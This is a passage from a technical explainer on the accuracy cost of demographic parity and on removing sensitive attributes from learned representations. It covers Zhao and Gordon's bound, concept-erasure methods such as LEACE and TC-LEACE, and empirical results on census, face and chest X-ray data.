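The second step compares the groups. Parity gives both the same approval rate, r, so the error rate is at least |0.8 − r| for men and at least |0.6 − r| for women. These are the distances from r to 0.8 and 0.6 on a number line. Going from 0.8 to 0.6 by way of r can't be shorter than going directly (the triangle inequality), so the two distances add up to at least 0.2. The sum is exactly 0.2 if r lies between the two base rates, and larger otherwise.

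The proof does not depend on the model, so the minimum holds for every algorithm and representation, regardless of the amount of training data or why the base rates differ. At least one group therefore has an error rate of at least half the gap between the base rates. The limit does not apply to conditional removal, because a perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds.

The minimum applies to the sum of the two groups' error rates, regardless of group size. If the bank had 900 male and 100 female applicants, it could approve 80% of each group. It would then make no mistakes about the men and 20 about the women, for an overall error rate of only 2%. Zhao and Gordon warn that a low overall error can hide a large one in a minority group. In the journal version, Zhao and Gordon (2022) extended the result to more than two groups, where the minimum has no simple formula but a computer can find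 it efficiently.

### Partial removal

Few methods achieve exact parity, so Zhao and Gordon also proved a version for approximate parity. The parity gap is the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions. The two error rates then add up to at least

base-rate gap − parity gap.

The proof is the same, with one more step. If the bank approves 75% of the men and 65% of the women, its parity gap is 0.10 and the minimum falls from 0.20 to 0.10.

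A similar bound applies to the representation itself, with the total variation distance in place of the parity gap. This distance is the largest difference between the groups in the share of people whose representations fall in any one region, so no decision rule built on the representation can have a larger parity gap. With equal numbers from each group, the best possible probe is right with probability ½ + ½ × distance. If that probe is right 55% of the time, the distance is 0.10, and the bank's error rates must again add up to at least 0.10.

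The probe has to be the best possible one. In the earlier example where one number is 0 for every woman and +1 or −1 for every man, linear probes do no better than chance, but the distance is 1, so the bound drops to zero. A method that removes only what linear probes can detect may therefore lose little accuracy simply because it leaves most of the attribute in place.

### Outcomes measured on a scale

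*Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) proves the matching result for models that predict a quantity, such as a salary, instead of a yes or no. If the predictions have the same distribution in both groups, the groups' errors add up to at least the Wasserstein distance between their outcome distributions. This distance is the average gap between the two groups' outcomes at the same percentile, taken over all percentiles.

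When error means the average absolute error, the distance is at least the difference between the groups' averages. If one group earns $50,000 on average and the other $58,000, the two errors must add up to at least $8,000. There can be a lower limit even when the averages are equal. Suppose everyone in one group earns $50,000, while half of the other group earns $40,000 and half earns $60,000. Every income in the second group is $10,000 away from $50,000, so the errors add up to at least $10,000.

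One of Zhao's examples shows that a model can have a minimum error above zero even when removing group information would not reduce its accuracy. The model's only input is a feature X that is unrelated to the group. The true outcome is X + 1 in one group and X − 1 in the other, so the distance between the groups' outcomes is 2. The best the model can do is predict X, which is wrong by 1 for everyone, so the two groups' errors add up to exactly 2. These predictions are already independent of the group, so requiring independence does not increase the error.

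### The census experiment

Zhao and Gordon tested their result on a standard data set from the 1994 US census. They trained neural networks on 30,162 adults to predict who earned at least $50,000 a year, and tested them on another 15,060. The sensitive attribute was gender. 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned that much, a base-rate gap of 0.197. Men made up 67.3% of the data.

The researchers trained the networks against an adversary attached to the last hidden layer and varied its weight, the λ from the first section. The last column below is 0.197 minus the parity gap, which is the minimum the theorem allows.

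| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' error rates | Parity gap | Minimum sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unconstrained) | 15.7% | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 0.278 | 0.190 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

Raising the weight to 5 reduced the network's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points and closed most of its parity gap. Raising it to 50 reduced accuracy by another 3.5 points but barely narrowed the gap further.

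These results are consistent with Zhao and Gordon's theory, as they say, but the theory doesn't explain them. The unconstrained network's errors already added up to 0.275, well above the 0.197 that exact parity requires, so under the theorem the network could have reached parity without making more errors. Between the first row and the fourth, the theoretical minimum rose by 0.157, while the actual sum rose by 0.020.

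Parity doesn't require the jump in error in the last row either. A network that predicts a low income for everyone satisfies parity exactly and has an error rate of about 24.6%. If a developer took the network from the fourth row and replaced its answer with "low income" for a random eighth of people, the parity gap would shrink to 0.028, the same as in the last row, and the error rate would be about 17.6% instead of 20.1%. The extra 2.5 percentage points in the last row must come from the training method.

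In the same paper, Zhao and Gordon proved a more hopeful result, that removing group information helps to equalize the groups' error rates if the best decision rule is nearly the same for both. The experiment gave this result limited support. The difference between the error rates fell only from 11.5 points to 10.6, and it was 11.2 at the highest weight. They attribute this to noise in the data and differences between the groups' best decision rules.

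### Where the extra errors come from

An imperfect model loses accuracy when it has to reverse some of its decisions. The table below describes another hypothetical bank, with 100 male and 100 female applicants. The bank knows each person's true chance of repaying and makes the fewest mistakes by approving everyone whose chance is above 50%.

| Chance of repaying | Men | Women | Best decision | Extra errors per reversed decision |
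|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 20 | approve | 0.8 |
| 60% | 20 | 0 | approve | 0.2 |
| 40% | 0 | 20 | refuse | 0.2 |
| 10% | 40 | 60 | refuse | 0.8 |

The last column is calculated from the first. If the bank approves someone with a 60% chance of repaying, it has a 40% chance of being wrong. If it refuses them, it has a 60% chance of being wrong, so refusing instead of approving adds 0.2 errors on average. For someone with a 90% chance of repaying, the same change adds 0.8.

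The bank approves 60 men and 20 women and expects 32 mistakes, 16 in each group. To equalize approval rates with the fewest added mistakes, it reverses its least certain decisions. It refuses the 20 men with a 60% chance of repaying and approves the 20 women with a 40% chance, which adds 8 expected mistakes. Both groups now have an approval rate of 40%, and the expected overall error rate has risen from 16% to 20%.

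The base rates here are 52% and 32%, so by the theorem, the groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.20. They added up to 0.32 before the change and 0.40 after it. The loss of accuracy depends on how many people are near the threshold and how near they are. If the 20 men had a 51% chance of repaying and the 20 women 49%, parity would add less than one mistake, even though the base-rate gap would still be about 16 points.

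The census results fit this account. To close 15.7 points of the parity gap, the network had to change its prediction for at least 5% of people, and its error rate rose by 0.9 points. That is fewer than one extra mistake for every five changed predictions, as expected if most of the changes involved people near the threshold.

### The exact price

*Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) turns this reasoning into a formula for the lowest error rate any classifier can have under demographic parity. The formula covers any number of groups and outcomes, including outcomes that nobody can predict perfectly.

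The formula uses optimal transport, which finds the way to move one distribution onto another with the least total movement. Each person starts on a line from 0 to 1 at their true probability of having the outcome. A positive prediction moves them to 1, and a negative one moves them to 0. The distance they travel is the chance that the prediction is wrong, so someone at 0.6 travels 0.4 to reach 1 and 0.6 to reach 0. Parity requires the same share of each group, q, to end up at 1. For each q, the formula finds the smallest average distance each group can travel and averages these distances, weighted by group size. It then picks the q with the lowest result, which is the minimum error rate under parity. The error added by parity is this minimum minus the error rate without the constraint. For the bank, the best q is 40%, the minimum is 20%, and parity adds 4 percentage points of error.

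Overall removal guarantees parity, so its accuracy loss is at least this minimum. Removal can in principle achieve the minimum, because the representation could consist of only the best classifier's decision. But that would defeat the purpose of a representation that a data owner sells for many uses. If the representation keeps more information, each task someone uses it for still has at least the minimum accuracy loss for that task.

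The price is different for squared error, which scores the predicted probabilities themselves. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, found the best predictions that have the same distribution in every group. Their example is salaries. Suppose a model predicts that a candidate from a minority group will earn $40,000, and that a candidate at the same percentile of the majority group will earn $48,000. If the minority makes up a quarter of the population, both candidates get ¼ × 40,000 + ¾ × 48,000 = $46,000. Everyone keeps their rank within their own group, and the average squared error rises by

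share of group 1 × share of group 2 × average squared difference between the groups' predictions at the same percentile.

This formula brings back the base-rate gap. If the model's probabilities are right on average within each group, the average difference between the groups' predictions equals the gap, so the price is at least

share of group 1 × share of group 2 × (base-rate gap)².

In the example with base rates of 30% and 10% and groups of equal size, the minimum increase in squared error is ½ × ½ × 0.04 = 0.01. Squared error rose by exactly this amount, from 0.150 to 0.160, when the model lost both the attribute and its proxy. For the census data, the minimum is about 0.0085. If the unconstrained model is right on average for each group, requiring independence when base rates differ therefore always increases squared error, but it may not increase the error rate.

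### When the model does not know the group

The bank in the example needs to know each applicant's sex to apply different rules to men and women. The law may forbid this, or the bank may not have the information. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, worked out the best predictions under parity when the model can't use the attribute. The prediction for each person depends on their expected outcome and on how much more typical their features are of one group than of the other, so the model in effect estimates the person's group and adjusts for it.

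Under an independence requirement, a bank may approve one woman and refuse another with the same 55% chance of repaying because the second woman's job history is more typical of men. A woman may also get a lower score than another woman who is less likely to repay. In some cases, raising its standards would lead the bank to approve a person it had previously refused.

Under parity, the lowest possible error is at least as high for a model without the group attribute as for a model with it, because fewer predictors are available without the attribute. But Zhao showed that in regression, imposing parity increases error less for the model without the attribute, since its error is larger to begin with.

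### When the price is zero

If the two groups have the same base rate, Zhao and Gordon's minimum is zero. For a yes-or-no outcome, having equal base rates is the same as the outcome being independent of the attribute. A perfect predictor therefore already satisfies parity, and requiring parity does not reduce its accuracy.

Even when base rates are identical, requiring parity can still reduce the accuracy of an imperfect predictor. Xian and colleagues give an example, worked out here with 900 loan applicants in each of two groups. In both groups, 300 would repay. The bank can identify them in the first group but has no useful information about the second, where everyone has a one-in-three chance of repaying. It makes the fewest mistakes, 300, by approving the 300 in the first group and nobody in the second. Under parity, its best option is to also approve 300 people from the second group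 at random. Of these, 200 won't repay, and the bank still refuses 200 who would, so it makes 400 mistakes and its error rate rises from 16.7% to 22.2%.

Requiring independence does not reduce accuracy if the true probabilities of the outcome, given all the model's inputs, have the same distribution in both groups. The same decision rule is then best for both groups and approves the same share of each.

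Requiring parity can also leave the error rate unchanged when the groups are very different. In another of Xian and colleagues' examples, everyone in one group has the outcome, and everyone in the other has a 50% chance of it. Predicting the outcome for everyone satisfies parity, and no classifier has a lower error rate. Likewise, in the example with base rates of 30% and 10%, the error rate was 20% with or without the attribute.

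### Estimates on real data

The formulas require each person's true probability of the outcome, which nobody knows. Researchers use a model's estimates instead, and Xian and colleagues proved that the extra error this causes is no larger than the average error in those estimates.

*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) estimates the lowest possible error for every level of parity, using only these probabilities and each person's group. The best classifier raises the 50% threshold for one group and lowers it for the other, by amounts inversely proportional to the groups' sizes. The smaller group's threshold moves further because a one-point change in its approval rate affects fewer people and so causes fewer mistakes. In the census data, women are about half as numerous as men, so if the men's threshold rises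 to 55%, the women's should fall to about 40%.

The error rates of Zhao and Gordon's network rose similarly between the first and fourth rows of the table, from 8% to about 9.5% for women and from 19.5% to about 20% for men.

Sharma and colleagues compared their curve with four published methods on synthetic data, on images and on a version of the same census data. Every method had higher errors than the curve, except one that calculates a different kind of lower limit. Several were well above it even with no fairness requirement. Some of the loss of accuracy attributed to parity in published comparisons may therefore come from the methods themselves. The curve for the census data might also be lower with a better model, since its probabilities came from a logistic regression.

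Changing the goal can also look like a loss of accuracy. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) used a common software tool to set separate thresholds for each group in eight evaluations, from criminal justice to education. On law student data, this cut the parity gap between racial groups from about 0.33 to 0.01 for three models. Two of them lost 15 to 16 points of accuracy, but the third lost only 1 point.

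Narla acknowledges that the tool chose thresholds to maximize balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people with and without the outcome, while the original models used the default threshold. On consumer loans, one model had predicted default for fewer than 4% of borrowers. After the adjustment, it predicted default for about 40% in every income group, although only 20% defaulted. Parity only requires equal rates across groups, and those rates could have been near 4%. The losses in this study are therefore a poor measure of how much accuracy is lost to parity itself.

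### When only a fixed number of people can get help

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found almost no loss of accuracy in four practical problems. Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of going to jail. San Jose, California, needed to choose which apartment buildings to inspect. El Salvador's education ministry could help 10,000 of about 300,000 students in one region stay in school. The fourth problem used public data from a US charity to pick 1,000 classroom fundraising projects likely to fail without help.

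The study measured accuracy by precision, the share of people on the list who had the problem. It measured fairness by recall, the share of people with the problem who made it onto the list. Before adjustment, recall was at least 50% higher for one group than for another in all four problems. In Kansas, recall was higher for white people than for others.

Rodolfa and colleagues ranked people within each group by the model's score and chose how many to take from each group so that recall was equal and the total stayed the same. They set these numbers using past data and tested them on a later period. Recall became much more equal, and precision changed by less than one percentage point in every problem. None of the changes was statistically significant, which is weak evidence of no effect with only a few test periods, but their small size is more convincing.

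These results don't contradict Zhao and Gordon, because Rodolfa and colleagues equalized recall, not the rate of positive predictions. A perfect model can list only people who have the problem and still reach the same share of those people in each group. Rodolfa and colleagues also left the models' representations unchanged, so the scores kept all the information about race, income or age that had helped to predict the outcome. They made the adjustment afterwards, using each person's known group. The study therefore doesn't show that removing the attribute from the representation would have reduced accuracy as little.

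When a programme has a limited number of places, even demographic parity need not reduce accuracy. Take 1,000 men and 1,000 women with the census base rates, so that 310 men and 113 women need help, and suppose that the programme can identify them perfectly. If it has 100 places, it can give 50 to men and 50 to women who all need them. It misses 323 people, but no other way of filling 100 places would miss fewer. With 423 places, the programme could reach everyone who needs help, but parity would give about 98 places to women who don't need them and leave out about 98 men who do. The error rates for men and women then add up to 0.197, the minimum in the theorem.

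Rodolfa and colleagues suggest a similar reason for their results. When a list is short, most people just above and just below the cutoff have the problem, so swapping some of them changes little. They expect larger losses when programmes have more places or when the model predicts much better for one group than for another.

Later work on limited resources has given mixed support. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) used Swiss records to assign unemployed people to training and job programmes. Fairness constraints slightly reduced the average chance of finding work, although some types of jobseeker gained and others lost. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) adjusted thresholds on three data sets, with enough resources to help only 25% of people. The size of the budget determined most of the results, and the weight given to fairness mattered only within a narrow range.

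*Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) proves that the price of fairness can be unlimited under some definitions, particularly when the decision-maker knows much more about one group than another. Suppose a programme has 100 places and can identify exactly 100 people in the first group who need help. In the second group, 100 of 10,000 people need help, but the programme can't tell which ones. To equalize recall, it must give about 99 places to random people in the second group and one to the first, so it reaches about 2 people who need help instead of 100. The paper also proposes a variant of equal recall and a rule based on proportional shares, and the price is limited under both.

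Better information about the second group would reduce this loss. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, cites earlier work in which researchers made models both fairer and more accurate by collecting more data or correcting for bias in their existing data.

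## Features shared by the attribute and the outcome

Zhao and Gordon's minimum depends only on the groups' base rates, so it doesn't show which part of a representation is damaged when a method removes the attribute. For linear removal, geometry does show this. Each representation is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space with one axis per number. The attribute's direction runs from the average point of one group to the average point of the other, and the outcome's direction runs from the average negative case to the average positive one. If the attribute and the outcome are associated, these directions overlap, so removing the attribute's direction also removes part of the outcome's.

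### Why equal averages defeat every linear probe

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess at predicting the attribute if and only if both groups have the same average representation.

A linear probe's score is a weighted sum, so its average score for a group equals its score at the group's average point. If two groups have the same average point, every linear probe gives them the same average score. Under the loss functions normally used to train probes, variation around a shared average only increases the loss, so the best probe gives everyone the same score. If the average points differ along some axis, a probe can always reduce its loss slightly by putting a small weight on that axis.

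Equal averages are a weak requirement, because the groups can still differ in their spread.

### A worked example with two coordinates

Suppose half the population has attribute A = 1 and half has A = 0, and each person's representation has two coordinates, A and the outcome Y, both 0 or 1. Y equals A for 80% of the people in each group, so the base rate of Y = 1 is 80% in the group with A = 1 and 20% in the group with A = 0.

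The average point is (0.8, 1) for group 1 and (0.2, 0) for group 0, a difference of (0.6, 1). The 1 comes from the attribute's own coordinate, and the 0.6 comes entirely from the higher base rate of positive cases in group 1.

Plain projection slides every point along the direction (0.6, 1) until all the points lie on a line at right angles to it. One number then describes each person, their position on that line:

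(Y − 0.6 A) / 1.17,

where 1.17 is the length of (0.6, 1). The table compares this with deleting the second coordinate.

| Person | Share of population | Original point | After projection | After deleting the second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, group 1 | 40% | (1, 1) | 0.34 | 1 |
| Negative, group 1 | 10% | (0, 1) | −0.51 | 0 |
| Positive, group 0 | 10% | (1, 0) | 0.86 | 1 |
| Negative, group 0 | 40% | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

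Projection gives both groups the same average, 0.17, as intended. It does this by placing everyone in group 1 about 0.51 below people in group 0 with the same outcome. As a result, the gap between a positive in group 1 and a negative in group 0 shrinks from 1 to 0.34. Group 1 contains 80% of the positives and group 0 contains 80% of the negatives, so these pairs make up 64% of all pairs of a positive and a negative and matter most for accuracy.

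The four values after projection are still distinct, and without noise a threshold of 0.17 would separate positives from negatives perfectly, but real representations are noisy. If each coordinate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best linear classifier has an AUC of about 0.94 on the original points, 0.76 after projection, and 0.92 after deleting only the second coordinate.

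Equal averages do not guarantee demographic parity. In the noise-free version, both groups also have the same average position, but a classifier with a threshold of 0.17 gives a positive prediction to 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0.

### The LEACE formula

Plain projection isn't the gentlest way to equalize two averages. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear edit that equalizes them while changing the representations as little as possible, measured by the average squared distance between old and new points. It is now a standard method because a developer can calculate it directly, without training anything. For a representation x,

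r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ).

The formula works from right to left:

- μ is the average representation of the whole population, so x − μ is how far this person is from the average.
- W is a whitening matrix. It stretches and squeezes the space until the points have the same spread in every direction and no two axes are correlated.
- P keeps only the part of the whitened point that lies along directions correlated with the attribute. With two groups there is one such direction.
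- W⁺ undoes the whitening, and the subtraction takes the result out of x.

With two groups, the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − t(x) × (difference between the group averages),

where t(x) is a weighted sum of the numbers in x − μ. Its average is exactly 1 higher in group 1 than in group 0, so subtracting it closes the gap between the averages. Many weighted sums have this property, and LEACE uses the one that varies least from person to person. In the noisy example, t is 0.30 times the first coordinate plus 0.82 times the second, each measured from its average. Since 0.30 × 0.6 + 0.82 × 1 = 1, the group averages become equal.

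Whitening matters when coordinates are correlated for reasons unrelated to the attribute. Suppose the first number in a representation is +1 or −1 at random, and the second is the first plus the attribute, also coded as +1 or −1. The group averages differ only in the second number, so plain projection sets that number to zero. LEACE subtracts only the attribute, which it recovers as the second number minus the first, and this leaves the second number equal to the first. The average squared change is 1 with LEACE and 2 with plain projection.

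This gentler edit doesn't help in the worked example. After any linear edit that removes the direction (0.6, 1), a linear classifier can use only the combination Y − 0.6 A, whatever its scale or position. A classifier trained on LEACE's output would therefore have the same AUC of 0.76.

The loss is much smaller when most of the evidence for the outcome lies outside the features it shares with the attribute. Belrose and colleagues used a method called LEACE to remove gender from representations that the language model BERT produced of biographies collected by De-Arteaga and colleagues. Accuracy in predicting occupation fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical difference between men and women in how often the classifier correctly predicted their occupation fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Words about a person's work presumably supply most of the evidence for their occupation, and little of that evidence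 lies along the single direction that LEACE removed. When the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited representations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the difference between men and women also rose, to 0.158.

### Overall and conditional removal

The first section defined overall and conditional removal in terms of information, but for linear removal both become conditions on averages. Overall removal requires the two groups to have the same average representation. Conditional removal requires this separately among people with a positive outcome and among people with a negative one.

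In the worked example, deleting the second coordinate achieves conditional removal, because every positive is at 1 and every negative is at 0 in both groups. It doesn't achieve overall removal, because group 1 still averages 0.8 and group 0 averages 0.2. Projection achieves overall removal by giving the groups equal averages, but it doesn't achieve conditional removal. Positives are at 0.34 in group 1 and 0.86 in group 0, so anyone who knows a person's outcome can easily tell their group.

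He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that if the base rates differ, no representation can satisfy both conditions and still carry a linear signal for the outcome.

The proof is short. Take any linear score, and suppose that conditional removal holds. The average score then depends only on the outcome. Call it g₁ for positives and g₀ for negatives. A group's average score is

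g₀ + base rate × (g₁ − g₀),

so the two groups' averages differ by

base-rate gap × (g₁ − g₀).

Overall removal requires this difference to be zero. If the base rates differ, g₁ must equal g₀, so the average score is the same for positives and negatives.

A more thorough method of removal doesn't avoid the conflict. He and colleagues also show that if a representation is independent of the attribute overall but still carries information about the outcome, it must reveal something about the attribute among people with the same outcome. This is the representation-level counterpart of the known incompatibility between demographic parity and equalized odds.

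With equal base rates, the conflict disappears, and conditional removal also achieves overall removal. Overall removal still does not guarantee conditional removal. Suppose the outcome and the attribute are two independent fair coin flips, and the representation records only whether they match. The representation is then independent of the attribute, but anyone who also knows the outcome can work out the attribute exactly.

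He and colleagues turned the conditional version into an edit called TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE). It uses the LEACE formula, but P now covers two directions, the difference between the groups among positives and the difference among negatives. The edit leaves in place the part of the overall difference that exists only because the base rates differ. In the worked example, both within-outcome differences are (0, 1), so a linear classifier can no longer use the second coordinate but can still use the first. To fit the edit, the developer needs both the outcome and the attribute for each person in the fitting data. The same edit then applies to everyone, including people whose outcome is not yet known.

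### Predicting the cost in advance

The proof also shows where overall removal does its damage. To equalize the averages, a linear score has to lower everyone in the group with the higher base rate, relative to people in the other group with the same outcome. If positives and negatives are equally far apart in both groups, the shift is

base-rate gap × distance between positives and negatives within a group.

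In the example this is 0.6 × 0.86 = 0.51. The shift doesn't change comparisons between two people in the same group. It hurts comparisons between a positive in the high-rate group and a negative in the low-rate group, and helps the reverse comparisons, which are always rarer.

He and colleagues use this to estimate the loss before anyone edits the representations:

1. Train a linear classifier for the outcome on the unedited representations, and measure its AUC separately within each group.
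2. Convert the AUC into a distance D between the average scores of positives and negatives, in standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, AUC = Φ(D/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.
3. Calculate the new AUC for pairs of people from different groups. It becomes Φ((1 − gap) × D/√2) for a positive in the high-rate group and a negative in the low-rate group, and Φ((1 + gap) × D/√2) for the reverse.
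4. Average the AUCs, weighting each kind of pair by how common it is.

In the noisy example, the within-group AUC is 0.91, which gives D = 1.88. The estimated AUC after removal is 0.70 for the 64% of pairs that are ranked less accurately, 0.98 for the 4% that are ranked more accurately, and 0.91 for the 32% within a single group. The weighted average is 0.78, close to the true value of 0.76. It is slightly too high because the method assumes that removal doesn't affect within-group comparisons, but projection also mixes in noise from the second coordinate.

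### Tests on 85 pairs of face attributes

He and colleagues tested the prediction on CelebA, which contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, labeled for 40 features such as smiling and heavy makeup. They chose 100 pairs of features in advance, treated one feature in each pair as the outcome and the other as the sensitive attribute, and kept the 85 pairs with enough photographs of every combination. The base-rate gaps ranged from 0 to 0.684, with the largest gap when smiling was the outcome and high cheekbones the attribute. They took the representations from four widely used image models. No celebrity appeared in both the training and the test data.

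After LEACE, linear classifiers lost an average of 0.011 to 0.014 in AUC from comparisons between groups. This loss was 0.031 to 0.039 in the third of attribute-outcome pairs with the strongest association, where the gap averaged 0.226. These comparisons accounted for about four fifths of the total loss in that third, and less than half in the third with the weakest association.

The advance estimate was off by about 0.003 on average and explained 92–96% of the variation between pairs. A simple regression on the base-rate gap was off by 0.014 and explained 41–53%. The gap alone predicts poorly because the loss also depends on how well the model separates positives from negatives and how common each kind of pair is.

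TC-LEACE cut the between-group loss to between 0.004 and 0.007. Nearly all of the benefit came from the most strongly associated third of pairs, where TC-LEACE eliminated about two thirds of the loss. For the weakest associations, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, as He and colleagues would expect, because it can remove two directions where LEACE removes one. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement did not reach the significance threshold that He and colleagues had set in advance, after they corrected for running twelve tests. The evidence from faces therefore supports conditional removal only when the outcome and the attribute are strongly linked.

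### Collapsed lungs and chest tubes

He and colleagues' other test uses a realistic scenario in which the attribute and the outcome are strongly associated. A hospital wants to share representations of chest X-rays so that others can train models to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), without revealing which patients had a chest tube. Doctors insert these tubes to drain the air around a collapsed lung. A chest tube is part of a patient's treatment history rather than a demographic attribute, but the geometry is the same.

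Experts marked collapsed lungs and tubes on 19,237 X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the X-rays with a tube and 11% of those without, a gap of 77 percentage points. The table shows AUC for detecting a collapsed lung in new patients, using representations from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. The second and third rows compare X-rays that show a collapsed lung with those that show neither a collapsed lung nor a tube.

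| | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, all X-rays | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung without a tube | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Collapsed lung with a tube | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Nonlinear classifier, all X-rays | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE lowered the linear classifier's performance by 0.176, and comparisons between groups accounted for 0.128 (73%) of that drop. The advance estimate for this part was 0.146, which was too high because LEACE equalizes the group averages exactly for the patients used to fit it but only approximately for new ones.

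The third row shows that collapsed lungs with a tube were the easiest to detect before the edit, because the tube is a clue, and much harder to detect than untreated ones afterwards. A doctor might not mind this, since someone has already treated those patients. The loss on untreated patients is more serious. TC-LEACE also did better than LEACE on those patients, so its advantage doesn't come only from leaving the tube available as a clue.

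TC-LEACE recovered 76% of the performance the linear classifier had lost, and it hid the tube about as well as LEACE did. He and colleagues gave a probe the true diagnosis along with the representation and measured how well it detected the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The AUC was 0.870 before any edit, 0.771 after LEACE and 0.767 after TC-LEACE. Neither edit came close to hiding the tube from this probe, which was allowed to be nonlinear. With representations from two other image models, TC-LEACE recovered about three quarters of the linear classifier's lost performance, but the probe's AUC was about 0.02 higher than after LEACE.

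Linear probes given the diagnosis did slightly better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE (0.624 against 0.606), although TC-LEACE is designed to make such probes fail. The cause is probably scarce data, since only about 100 of the X-rays used to fit the edit showed a tube without a collapsed lung, too few to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions accurately. When the researchers fitted the edits to the same X-rays that the hospital would release, linear probes fell to chance after TC-LEACE (0.50 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.48 among those with one). After LEACE they still scored 0.56 and 0.53, as the theorem predicts for a representation that has equal overall averages but still carries a linear signal for the diagnosis.

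Nonlinear classifiers lost little under either edit, since a linear edit leaves them other ways to find a collapsed lung.

Subtracting the average difference between groups can make the attribute easier to detect when the outcome is known. He and colleagues tried a published method that computes the difference between the average representations of X-rays with and without a tube, then subtracts it from every X-ray that shows a tube. In the worked example, the same procedure subtracts (0.6, 1) from everyone in group 1. A positive in group 1 lands at (0.4, 0), while a positive in group 0 stays at (1, 0). The attribute's coordinate is now the same for both, but the outcome's coordinate differs by group. On the X-rays, a nonlinear probe given the diagnosis detected the tube with an AUC of 0.944 after this edit, up from 0.877 without it.

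### Protecting the outcome's covariance

Another approach still aims for overall removal but tries to preserve information about the outcome. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduced SPLINCE, a linear edit that equalizes the group averages without changing the covariance between each number in the representation and the outcome. Covariance measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together. No such edit exists if the attribute and the outcome have exactly the same direction in the representation.

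In the worked example, SPLINCE would stretch what remains after removal. The first coordinate becomes 1.56 × (Y − 0.6 A), plus a constant, and positives again average exactly 1 more than negatives. But the noise and the shift between the groups stretch by the same factor, so the ranking of people doesn't change and the AUC stays at 0.76.

He and colleagues point out that, for an attribute with two values, SPLINCE and LEACE remove the same direction. Linear classifiers retrained on either version therefore make identical predictions, as long as training doesn't penalize large weights. On the chest X-rays, the AUC of retrained linear classifiers and probes differed by at most 0.009 between the two edits. SPLINCE could still help a developer who wants to keep using an existing classifier without retraining it, because that classifier was fitted to the outcome signal at its original strength.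 The theorem still applies to SPLINCE. Since it keeps the linear signal for the outcome, it must leave the attribute linearly readable within at least one outcome whenever the base rates differ.

### Conditional removal during training

A developer who trains the whole model can build in conditional removal from the start. In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) trained a network against two adversaries that tried to predict the sensitive attribute, one using only people with a positive outcome and the other using only people with a negative outcome. They also trained the network to predict the outcome, with a loss that gave positive and negative cases equal total weight regardless of how common each was.

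If both adversaries fail completely, and no better probe could succeed, any classifier built on the representation satisfies equalized odds. The share of positives it correctly identifies (the true positive rate) is then the same in both groups, and so is the share of negatives it wrongly labels positive (the false positive rate). Each group's rate of positive predictions is

base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate,

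so the parity gap is the base-rate gap multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. In the bank example, 80% of male and 60% of female applicants would repay. If the bank approves 90% of those who would repay and 10% of those who wouldn't, it approves 74% of men and 58% of women. The parity gap is 16 points, or 0.2 × 0.8.

The parity gap can therefore equal the base-rate gap but not exceed it, so Zhao and Gordon's minimum can fall to zero. In this bank, both groups would also have an error rate of 10%. Zhao and colleagues show that under equalized odds, the groups' error rates are equal whenever the false positive rate equals the false negative rate, the share of positives that the classifier misses.

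Real models can lose accuracy even when the minimum loss is zero. Zhao and colleagues compared their method with others on the census data from the previous section and on COMPAS, a data set used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend within two years. In COMPAS, 40.0% of white and 52.9% of Black defendants reoffended. Every method lost some accuracy as the weight on removing the sensitive attribute increased, but Zhao and colleagues' method lost the least.

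On the census data, the same method was the only one that nearly equalized the error rates of men and women, which differed by about 12 points under the others. It also became a good deal less accurate, but much of that drop probably came from how its prediction loss was weighted, not from removing sex from the representation. The loss gave high and low earners equal total weight. Since only 24.6% of people earned at least $50,000, each high earner counted about three times as much as each low earner. This weighting causes more low earners to be misclassified as high earners, and low earners are most of the population. Zhao and colleagues attribute the damage to the weighting, so the adversaries weren't the problem in principle.

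Conditional removal can also reduce accuracy, as the worked example shows on a small scale. Deleting the attribute's coordinate reduced the AUC of the best linear classifier from 0.94 to 0.92, because membership of group 1 was itself evidence of a positive outcome. The loss can be larger when the groups differ, among people with the same outcome, along a direction that also separates positives from negatives, as when signs of disease look like signs of ageing.

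### What the conditional route leaves in place

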